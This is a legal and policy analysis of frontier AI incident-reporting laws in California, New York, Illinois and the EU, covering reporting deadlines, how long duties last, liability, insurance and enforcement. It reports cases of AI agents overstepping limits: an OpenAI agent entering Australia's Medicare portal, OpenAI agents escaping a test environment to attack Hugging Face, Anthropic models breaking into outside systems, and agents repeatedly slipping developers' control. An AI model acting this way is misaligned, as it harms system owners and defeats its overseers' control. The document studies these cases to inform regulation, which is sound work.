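Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws require actual harm. If a criminal group steals a model's parameters and nobody has yet been hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule does not cover the theft either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Even if the developer learned that the thieves planned an attack for the following week, neither reporting deadline would apply, though a responsible company would call the police anyway.

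SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, under which the theft of a model's parameters also counts if it leads to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but does not affect what the company must report.

The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its own developer, does not require an injury. But it does not cover a model that openly breaks into a stranger's computer.

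The EU Code covers more, since a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if no one is injured. But its glossary does not define such a breach, and signatories do not have to report near misses separately. A signatory includes them in a report on a serious incident only if it has found a pattern connected with that incident.

Hospitals offer some evidence of how many events a definition can leave out. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, US health department inspectors examined 266 cases in which hospital care had harmed a patient and found that the hospitals' own systems had missed 49 per cent of them, often because staff did not regard what had happened as harm. Of the 94 cases the systems did capture, the hospitals should have reported 15 to the authorities but reported only five. AI companies log their models'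 actions more thoroughly than hospitals log care, so the proportions may differ. But their staff also have to recognise an event as reportable before any deadline helps.

The main argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one would produce too many reports. OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour covered billions of runs. If one run in 10 million involved some unauthorised access, 2 billion runs would produce 200 reports, most of them trivial. A drafter can limit the number by letting developers group similar events in one report, as the EU Code does, or by requiring a report only when a model enters a system without its owner's consent.

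### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the company said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

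Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates of what happened next from documents that the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of older runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. That was 84 days after the event, or 83 by Australian time, because it was early on 19 June in Canberra when the agent got into the portal.

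If the event had qualified, and if OpenAI first had the relevant facts on 12 August, the rules would have produced these dates:

| Rule | Report due | Would the event have qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from the event (no regime uses this) | 21 June | Not applicable |
| New York and Illinois, reasonable belief | 15 August | Almost certainly not, and neither law was in force |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Doubtful |
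| California, discovery | 27 August | Almost certainly not |
| New York, if a determination on 8 September (an invented date) started the time | 11 September | Almost certainly not, and the law was not in force |

OpenAI's email would have been 14 days late under California's rule and 26 days late under the reasonable-belief test. It would have been a day early if the 72 hours had started with a determination on 8 September.

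On the public facts, however, the state definitions do not cover the event. Nobody was hurt, nobody stole the model's parameters, and the harm was far below the catastrophic threshold. The agent bypassed the portal's restrictions, but none of these accounts describes it deceiving OpenAI. Under the EU Code, a regulator might call the intrusion a cyberattack, but would have to show that it was serious and that European law applied when an internal model accessed an Australian website.

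Even a report filed on time would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the owner of the system the model had entered. The Office may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the Act does not require anyone to tell the system's owner about the entry.

About 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI documented the intrusion, and the other 29 passed before it sent the email. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of the event can shorten only the second delay. To shorten the first, a law would have to require monitoring, or start the period when the developer discovered the event "or would have discovered it with reasonable monitoring". This wording gives a company less reason to avoid looking, but a court would have to decide what monitoring is reasonable across billions of runs.

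### The European Commission's questions

The Medicare intrusion was one of several in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. European Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

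The Commission's AI Office had already asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models on the market. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

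Her complaint suggests a problem that shorter deadlines would not fix. Each report under the EU Code describes one incident or a group of similar ones, so a supervisor who has received many reports still may not know how many incidents a company has had. A running total in every report would help, as would a count in the regular reports.

The companies may also dispute whether they had to report at all. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on that reading.

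In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### An early notice or a full account

OpenAI attributed its delay in the Medicare case to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account and should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

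Companies have decent reasons to wait before reporting. An early notice may be wrong, and an authority that receives many false alarms will take the next notice less seriously. Investigators who spend the first three days writing to regulators have less time to contain the damage. A company may also fear that a hasty report will be used as evidence against it.

The law can address most of the last worry. The EU Code's recitals state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith also helps. Australia plans to go further. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, including mandatory reporting within a fixed period and some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. It has not decided how long that period will be, according to HeadTopics'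 *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The other worries apply mainly to long reports. On California's form, a company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and states whether the incident involved internal use. It can usually write that in an afternoon. A complete account is of little use if it arrives late, to someone whose system is still vulnerable. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal five days after OpenAI's email. If it had received a two-line warning on 15 August and worked at the same pace, it could have confirmed the weakness by 20 August, three weeks before the email arrived.

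Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* describes OpenAI's reporting policy, which puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Keeping a weakness out of the news until it is repaired makes sense, but it does not justify keeping the weakness from the person who has to repair it.

An early notice helps only if someone reads it promptly. OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and they saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials heard of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it receives but sets no deadline for the review, even though it sets deadlines in hours for developers.

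The EU Code's sequence of reports is the best of the existing models, and a state could adopt a shorter version of it:

"The developer shall notify the office and the owner of any affected system within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that a frontier model has entered a computer system without permission, or that a person has obtained the model's parameters without permission. The notice shall state what the developer knows and what it does not yet know. The developer shall update the notice every four weeks until it has resolved the incident."

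This clause would have covered the Medicare portal, and Services Australia would have heard by 15 August. It would also cover many minor intrusions, so the office would need staff to sort them and the power to exempt kinds of event that prove harmless.

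## Deciding how long the duty lasts

A 72-hour reporting deadline has no effect if the company that trained the model no longer has a duty to report, or no longer exists, when the incident happens. Most of SB 53's duties depend on the developer's status, so a drafter has to check the Act's definitions against each stage in the life of a model and of the company that developed it.

| Event | California, SB 53 | EU Code |
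|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Company becomes a frontier developer if it intends to pass 10^26 operations | Risk assessment covers development; framework due within 4 weeks of notifying the Commission and at least 2 weeks before release |
| Release | Transparency report due | Model report due; market monitoring starts |
| Withdrawal | No rule | Market monitoring ends; security measures continue |
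| Publication of the parameters | Counts as a release | Security measures end |
| Revenue falls below $500 million | Large developer's duties end the following January | No revenue test, though small and medium-sized firms may report in less detail |
| Sale of the model, or insolvency | No rule | No rule |

### When duties start

The California Legislature defines a company as a frontier developer from the first day of a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so designing the run or buying chips beforehand is not enough.

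Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, likes the results and continues to 1.2 × 10^26. It probably became a frontier developer when it decided to continue, and the only evidence of that date may be a few internal messages.

The definitions also leave doubt about whether a model still in training is covered. A "frontier model" is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, a half-trained model is not yet a frontier model. A company training its first frontier model would therefore be a frontier developer without a frontier model, and could argue that it had nothing to report if the half-trained model escaped the company's controls and injured someone. A court would probably reject this argument, because the Legislature deliberately included people who have only started training. Adding "or is being trained" to the definition would remove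 the doubt.

Under an early version of New York's bill, anyone planning to train a model that would make them a large developer had to write a safety protocol before training and send the state a redacted copy. The amended law has no such duty.

### When duties end

California's definition also includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. A company that trained one frontier model in 2026 and then left the business remains a frontier developer in California for as long as it exists, and must still report critical safety incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* instead defines a developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. A company that has finished its last training run could argue that it no longer fits this definition. The argument is weak because it would mean that the reporting duty lapsed between training runs, but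 California's wording avoids it.

The status of large developer does end, but it starts and ends late because the test uses the preceding year's revenue. If a company's revenue rises from $200 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028, it becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2029. If its revenue falls to $400 million in 2031, its duties to follow a framework and send summaries of internal-use risk end on 1 January 2032. The company may be cutting its safety staff to save money at that time. It must still report incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state could not fine it under the Act for failing to report them.

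New York's original approach did not have this problem. The early print defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. Because that total could never fall, the status was permanent. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the amendment narrowed the group of large developers by replacing this test with one based on revenue. The change also means that a developer can lose the status if its revenue falls. A drafter who prefers a revenue test could provide that a large developer keeps the status for five years after its revenue falls below the threshold.

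In California, a developer's duties continue after it withdraws a model from sale. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "storage", so the developer's framework should still cover a retired model on its servers. Under the EU Code, signatories stop monitoring a model when they retire it from the market, but their security duty continues. The Code exempts from that duty any model less capable than one whose parameters are publicly available, so a developer may stop guarding a model because a competitor has published a better one. This is sensible if a thief would gain nothing from stealing the weaker model, but a model that is less capable overall can still be better at biology.

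A sale is a harder case because someone who buys only the parameters has not trained anything, and so is not a frontier developer in California, however rich. The seller is still a frontier developer but may no longer control the model or see how people use it. New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement after a transfer, but neither law passes the framework and reporting duties to the buyer. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* penalises "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, so a buyer might owe $1,000 a day, although the Act does not define "large frontier model".

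In an early print of New York's bill, a buyer became the large developer if it received all the intellectual property rights and the seller kept none. This works for a complete sale, but a seller that kept one minor right would have stayed responsible for a model that someone else controlled. A better rule would give the duties to whoever controls the model's parameters, and require the seller to hand over its test records and keep a copy of them.

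If a developer goes bankrupt, the model's parameters may be its most valuable asset, and the trustee's job is to raise money for creditors. The closest American precedent is *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), a case about waste oil in which the Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon contaminated property in breach of state laws that protect public health from identified hazards. A state might persuade a court to treat a dangerous model the same way, but it would first need a law requiring someone to secure or delete the parameters. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its security practices and follow its own framework, which is a weak basis for an order against a trustee.

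### Parameters that anyone can download

In California, publishing a model's parameters counts as deployment and requires a transparency report. After that, the Act does not require the developer to find out what people do with the copies. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the developer discovers it, which may never happen if the developer does not monitor the copies. If someone else removes the safeguards from a copy and uses it in an attack, it is also unclear whether the altered copy still counts as one of the developer's own frontier models.

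The EU Code has a similar gap because it requires monitoring only until the model's "retirement" from the market. A developer could take down its official download page and argue that it had retired the model, even though every existing copy would still work.

After publication, the developer can still follow public forums where people share modified versions of the model, test whether new software makes it more dangerous, and warn the people who would have to defend against it. A law could require these steps for as long as the model gives attackers significant help.

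### Keeping the evidence

The example in the last column of this table is a model that a developer releases on 1 March 2027 and withdraws on 1 March 2031.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long | Until, in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | 1 March 2032 |
| Illinois | Full audit reports | Deployment plus 5 years | 1 March 2036 |
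| New York's early print | Safety protocol, test records and audit reports | Deployment plus 5 years | 1 March 2036 |
| EU Code, Commitment 10 | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least 10 years from release | 1 March 2037 |
| EU Code, serious incidents | Information gathered about the incident | At least 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | Depends on the incident |

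The first date assumes that the five years start when the developer publishes the redacted document, but the statutes do not specify when they start. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the New York bill that the governor signed in December 2025 set shorter periods for some records than the early print did: five years for documents about the safety protocol, and the model's life plus five years for the audit summary. The 2026 amendment kept only the five-year period for redacted information.

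California's five-year duty to keep records applies only to developers that redact something, and nothing in the Act requires any developer to keep raw test results. The early print of New York's bill required records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Suppose an attack in 2033 leads investigators to the model. They can read the developer's published summary, which reports that the model did not reach the developer's threshold for biological weapons. If the developer destroyed the redacted scores in 2032, investigators may be unable to prove that the summary was misleading, that staff had seen a warning or that the developer ignored its own framework. Courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it anticipates a lawsuit, but in 2032 nobody would have had reason to anticipate this one.

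None of these rules requires the developer to keep the model itself. Without the parameters, investigators cannot run the model again to see whether it would have given the attacker the same help. The EU Code gives developers a reason to delete the parameters, because doing so ends their security duty. A regulator could reconcile security with the need for evidence by requiring developers to keep one encrypted copy offline.

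Retention periods should start at withdrawal, because a period that starts at release can end while people are still using the model. When the parameters are public, a period of "deployment plus five years" may never end, and the developer may not last that long. US rules for carbon storage offer a solution by requiring the operator to keep its monitoring records for 10 years after a site closes and then deliver them to the regulator, which arranges further storage.

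### Waste sites and carbon storage

Environmental law ends long duties in two main ways, on a set date or when the operator has proved that the site is safe.

Under US federal rules, the owner of a closed hazardous-waste landfill must maintain and monitor it for 30 years. The regulator can shorten the period if the evidence shows that less time is enough to protect people and the environment. It can also extend it, for example if groundwater tests suggest that harmful amounts of waste could escape. If the regulator does nothing, the duty ends after 30 years, even though the waste is still there.

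US rules for carbon storage, in which companies inject carbon dioxide deep underground to keep it out of the atmosphere, require the operator to monitor the site after injection stops. The default period is 50 years, unless the operator can justify a shorter one. Before closing the site, the operator must show that the project does not endanger underground sources of drinking water. If it cannot show this after 50 years, it must keep monitoring.

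The European Union's 2009 directive on carbon storage also lets the operator hand the site to the state once all the available evidence indicates that the carbon dioxide will remain completely and permanently contained. Normally at least 20 years must pass after closure, but the authority can accept an earlier transfer if it is convinced of this sooner. The operator must show that the gas has behaved as its models predicted and that the site has no detectable leaks and is becoming more stable. It must also seal the site, remove its equipment and pay at least the expected cost of 30 years of monitoring. If a problem appears later and the operator was at fault, for instance because it hid information, the state can recover its costs from the operator.

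A fixed date is easy to check, and a company can budget for it, but it can release the company while the danger continues. A duty that ends only on proof that the danger has passed avoids this, but it may never end, which makes the company harder to sell and gives it a reason to keep arguing with the regulator. The EU's transfer is a fair compromise, since the operator can eventually leave but has to pay first.

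AI developers would find the proof harder to provide. Like Yucca Mountain, a carbon store changes slowly, and it usually becomes safer as pressure falls and the gas dissolves or turns into minerals. A published model might become harmless as defences improve, or more dangerous when somebody connects it to better tools, so 20 years without incident would be weaker evidence that it is safe.

To end the duty for a model that never left its servers, a developer could show that it has deleted every copy except the encrypted one and found no sign of theft. For a published model, it could show through new tests that the model, with the best tools then available, gives attackers no significant help. In judging how much help the model adds, testers should not count other published models of similar danger as alternatives. Otherwise ten developers could each cite the other nine's models, and all ten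 could be released from the duty.

A statute could combine the two approaches as follows:

"The developer's duties for a frontier model last for 10 years after it withdraws the model or publishes its parameters, and then continue until it demonstrates to the office that the model no longer contributes materially to catastrophic risk. The office shall decide within six months of receiving the demonstration."

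The ten-year period is a judgement, as the period in any such rule would be. This clause concerns only the developer's duties. Whether the statute itself should expire is a separate question.

### Money set aside in advance

Somebody has to pay for the monitoring if the operator fails before the duty ends. Environmental regulators require operators to arrange financial security in advance, either as money or as a guarantee. The owner of a hazardous-waste landfill can use a trust fund, insurance, a bank's letter of credit or a surety bond, in which another company promises to pay or do the work. The owner can also pass a test of its own financial strength or get a guarantee from its parent company. These last two options are the cheapest, but they are the least useful in a crisis because a financially strong company can be bankrupt a few years later.

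In AI, a bond would work best for costs that a regulator can estimate. If keeping the records, guarding the stored copy and monitoring a published model cost $2 million a year for 10 years, the developer would need to set aside about $17 million at a discount rate of 3 per cent. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue could afford that. The fund's trustee could keep paying for the work after the developer had dissolved, but the fund could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

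### Time limits on claims

Victims' claims also expire, usually under a limitation period, a long-stop, or both. A limitation period gives the victim a number of years to sue, often counted from when they discovered the harm. A long-stop, which American lawyers call a statute of repose, ends the right to sue a fixed time after an event such as the sale of the product, even if nobody has discovered the harm.

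The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets two time limits on claims. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. They have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their claim also expires 10 years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if they could not sue within 10 years because a personal injury was slow to appear.

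Suppose a developer starts selling a defective model on 1 March 2027 and the harm appears 12 years later, on 1 March 2039.

| What happens | Can the victim still sue under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A person receives a harmful treatment in 2028 because of the model's error, and the injury first shows in 2039 | Yes. The long-stop is 1 March 2052, but the three years start once the person knows or should know the relevant facts |
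| An attacker uses the model in 2039, and people fall ill the same week | Probably not. The claims expired on 1 March 2037, two years before anybody was hurt |
| The same attack destroys private homes | No. The 25-year period applies only to personal injury |
| The attacker used a version that the developer had substantially modified and released on 1 March 2031 | Yes, until 1 March 2041 |

The second row matters most for catastrophic risk. The 25-year exception was meant for injuries that develop slowly, such as a cancer that appears decades after exposure. In the attack, the misuse comes late but the injury is immediate, so the exception probably does not apply. To cover late misuse, a drafter could count the 10 years from the date the developer last supplied the model. This would not help with published parameters, which people can use long after that date.

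The directive also leaves out many large losses. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover property they use exclusively for work. The owner of a destroyed power station would have to rely on other law.

In California, an injured person generally has two years to sue for negligence, and courts can start that period when the person discovers the injury and its cause. Someone hurt in 2039 could therefore sue over a decision made in 2027, but the developer could have destroyed the redacted test scores in 2032, leaving the victim with very little evidence. Illinois sets an outer limit of 10 or 12 years on strict product liability claims, although courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product.

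SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to seek a penalty, and California's general limit for statutory penalties is one year. If courts applied that limit from the date of the violation, the state could lose its claim four years before the developer was allowed to destroy the redacted information. A legislature should set a longer period and start it when the violation is discovered.

US nuclear law goes further for the most serious accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, victims of an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" can sue within three years of learning of their injury and its cause, however long after the accident that is. This rule would suit a catastrophe caused by AI, provided the law also required evidence and money for compensation to be kept available for that long.

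### Insurance and its limits

None of the four regimes requires developers to buy insurance. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers liable for certain harms from advanced AI even if they were careful (strict liability), and requiring them to carry insurance in proportion to the danger of their models. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more if they are weak. Insurance can also compensate victims when the developer cannot.

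The usual objection is that a catastrophe could cost far more than any insurer would cover. This limit weakens the incentive to prevent harm as well as reducing compensation. In the earlier example, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of $100 billion in damage gives an expected loss of $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million expects to lose only $500,000 a year, so a premium based on that figure reflects 0.5 per cent of the total expected loss. Insurers also have no record of such losses on which to base premiums, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

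Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for some of the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe happened. This depends on a smaller accident occurring first, which may not happen, and on a court estimating how likely the larger one was, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

Companies can raise more money by sharing the cost of an accident, as they do in nuclear power. Each operator of a large American reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that amount, the Price-Anderson Act caps their liability, and Congress decides what to do next. The cap is a subsidy, because the public bears the risk of the largest accidents without charging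 the industry for it.

Ten AI developers that each promised $2 billion would create a pool of $20 billion. Careful companies would object to paying for careless ones, but they would also have a reason to watch their competitors and demand common standards. The promises would need financial security, since an accident large enough to require the pool might ruin several members.

A pool also deals better with late harm than liability insurance, which usually covers either harm that occurs or claims made during the policy period. A policy from 2027 would therefore normally pay nothing for an attack in 2039, and a developer that dissolved in 2033 would have no later policy. If the law required insurance only while a company sells its models, this attack would be uninsured, but an industry pool could still pay the victims.

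## Making a breach provable before the harm occurs

An industry pool could compensate the victims of an attack in 2039, but a fine after the attack would come too late to prevent it. A state has to act against a careless developer before any harm occurs, and a court will want proof that the developer has already broken the law. Whether the state can find that proof depends largely on how the legislature worded the duty.

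### Steps, results and promises

A process duty requires a developer to take stated steps, such as testing a model before release. An outcome duty requires it to achieve or avoid a stated result. The three state laws rely mainly on process duties and a duty on the developer to keep its own published commitments.

| Duty | Sample wording | Evidence of a breach before any harm |
|---|---|---|
| Process | "The developer shall test each model for help with biological weapons before release" | No record of a test before the release date |
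| Outcome, the harm itself | "The developer shall keep the annual probability of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000" | Practically none |
| Outcome, a present result | "The developer's safeguards shall block 99 per cent of the requests in the regulator's test" | A test result below 99 per cent |
| Own commitment | "The developer shall comply with its published framework" | The framework's text, and records showing that the developer did something else |

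If the law requires a test before release and the company has no record of one, the state can bring its case the day after the release. But a company can run the test carelessly, learn nothing from it and still comply.

A limit on the probability of catastrophe addresses what people care about, but it is almost impossible to enforce. Ten years without a catastrophe rule out only annual hazards above about 26 per cent, so a clean record cannot show that a developer stayed below 1 in 10,000. Even a catastrophe would not prove a breach, because an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance will occasionally happen to a developer that met the limit.

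A legislature can make a breach provable before harm occurs by requiring a result that testers can measure today, such as the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards block. The regulator would have to keep the test requests secret and change them often, or developers would build safeguards that pass the test but fail on other dangerous requests.

American workplace law offers another solution. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, and the safety agency can penalise an employer before anyone is hurt. The agency must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. This test works well for an unguarded saw, but experts would dispute the first three points for a new AI model. However, a developer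 that lists a danger in its own framework could hardly deny recognising it.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed was similar. It required reasonable safeguards and forbade releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules. The amended Act dropped that ban. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that year's state bills focused on transparency partly because of the controversy over the vetoed SB 1047.

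### What California has to prove

SB 53 allows penalties against a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework.

A breach is usually easiest to prove when a required document is missing. If a company releases a new frontier model without a transparency report, the Attorney General needs only the release date and the company's website to prove it. A breach is harder to prove when a quarterly summary is missing, because a company that has assessed nothing may have nothing to send.

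A duty not to make misleading statements is the most promising option for long-term risks, because the state can compare what a company said with what it knew at the time. Suppose a developer publishes an estimate that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Nobody can show that the estimate is wrong. But if the developer's safety team had put the figure at 1 in 100 and managers left that out, the state could argue that the estimate was misleading when it was published.

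The California Legislature exempted any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so honesty alone is not enough. A manager who sincerely believed the lower figure but never read the team's analysis would probably fail the reasonableness requirement. The Act does not specify who has to prove good faith. Courts usually require the party relying on an exception to prove that it applies, but a cautious prosecutor would collect evidence about good faith anyway.

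Whether the state can prove a breach of a framework depends on how precisely the developer wrote it. A developer might promise, "Once a model passes our hacking threshold, we will not use it internally until an outside firm has confirmed our security." To prove a breach of that promise, the state needs the dates of the test result, the first internal use and the outside firm's letter. If the framework promises only "appropriate security measures", the state needs an expert to explain what was appropriate, and the company will bring its own expert.

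This problem came up within weeks of the Act taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and read it as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A company that writes its own rule can therefore benefit from writing it unclearly. To prevent this, a legislature could add a sentence telling courts to resolve any ambiguity in a framework against the developer, as they often resolve ambiguity in an insurance policy against the insurer.

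The state also has to learn that something is wrong, and because SB 53 requires no audit, employees may be the best informants. The Act lets employees who report a violation to the Attorney General sue if the company retaliates. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a missing test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

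Legislators removed several other sources of proof to reduce opposition to the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they dropped whistleblower protection for contractors and the plan for independent audits, made some types of incident reportable only if they caused harm, and added the exception for good-faith statements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

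### How much a breach costs

The smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer has just over $500 million in annual revenue, so California's maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of its revenue.

| Regime | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
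| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% or slightly more | 3% |

A company with revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

A penalty deters a company only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the law. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by skipping a test and releasing its model early, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the state will discover this and win in court. A $1 million penalty would then cost it $200,000 on average. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million for the developer to expect to lose money by skipping the test.

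This calculation leaves out other ways a lawsuit hurts a company. A lawsuit exposes internal emails, frightens customers and gives injured people evidence for their own claims, and a company preparing to go public might fear these effects more than the fine. Still, a legislature shouldn't rely mainly on them to deter breaches.

The total penalty also depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. If a developer ignores a security commitment for 200 days, the maximum is $1 million if the whole period is one violation and $200 million if each day is a separate one. New York and Illinois impose daily penalties for operating without a current disclosure statement, but not for ignoring a framework. For duties that last for years, the counting method can affect the total more than the amount per violation does, so a drafter should specify it.

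In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties. Illinois also requires an audit. According to a law-firm summary in National Law Review, the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and must assess the developer's internal controls and its "substantial compliance" with the Act. A developer that fails to obtain an audit can be fined for that alone, which gives the state an easy case against a company that avoids inspection. However, the auditor can overlook small departures because compliance need only be "substantial", and the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

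The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider for refusing access or for giving incomplete or misleading answers, and it can prove these breaches without predicting anything. The EU Code is voluntary, so failing to follow it is not in itself an offence. The Commission has to show a breach of the AI Act, whose duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is much less specific than the Code. The Commission had announced no fine under these provisions by early December 2026.

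### The first large lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and its title does not mention SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under each of those laws. There seems to have been no public action for penalties under SB 53 itself.

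SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, and a breach of another statute can count as one. The older laws also have practical advantages, because SB 53 provides only for money penalties. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

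The state's case resembles a misleading-statement claim under SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. If the state can prove these allegations, it won't need to estimate the chance of a future catastrophe.

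OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The suit also shows how much the state depends on the company for evidence. International Business Times UK reports the complaint as saying that OpenAI itself told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office served a subpoena around the end of September. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to the office, OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions and the full extent of the problem is therefore unknown.

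The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. An old law with a small penalty per violation may cost OpenAI more than SB 53 would, although the state would have to show that the company misled the public on a similar scale.

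### Rewriting the promise

A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can change it. Under SB 53, the developer must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification and gives the state no chance to object.

Suppose a framework requires three months of extra security work once a model passes a certain test. The model passes on 1 March. On 2 March the company raises the threshold so that the model no longer passes, on 3 March it releases the model, and on 1 April it publishes the new framework with an explanation. The company would say that it complied with the framework in force when it released the model. The state would reply that a developer must comply with the framework it has published, and that on 3 March the company had published only the old one. The state has the better argument, since publication would otherwise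 mean little, but the Act does not settle the point. If the company had instead published the change on 2 March, the state would have almost no case.

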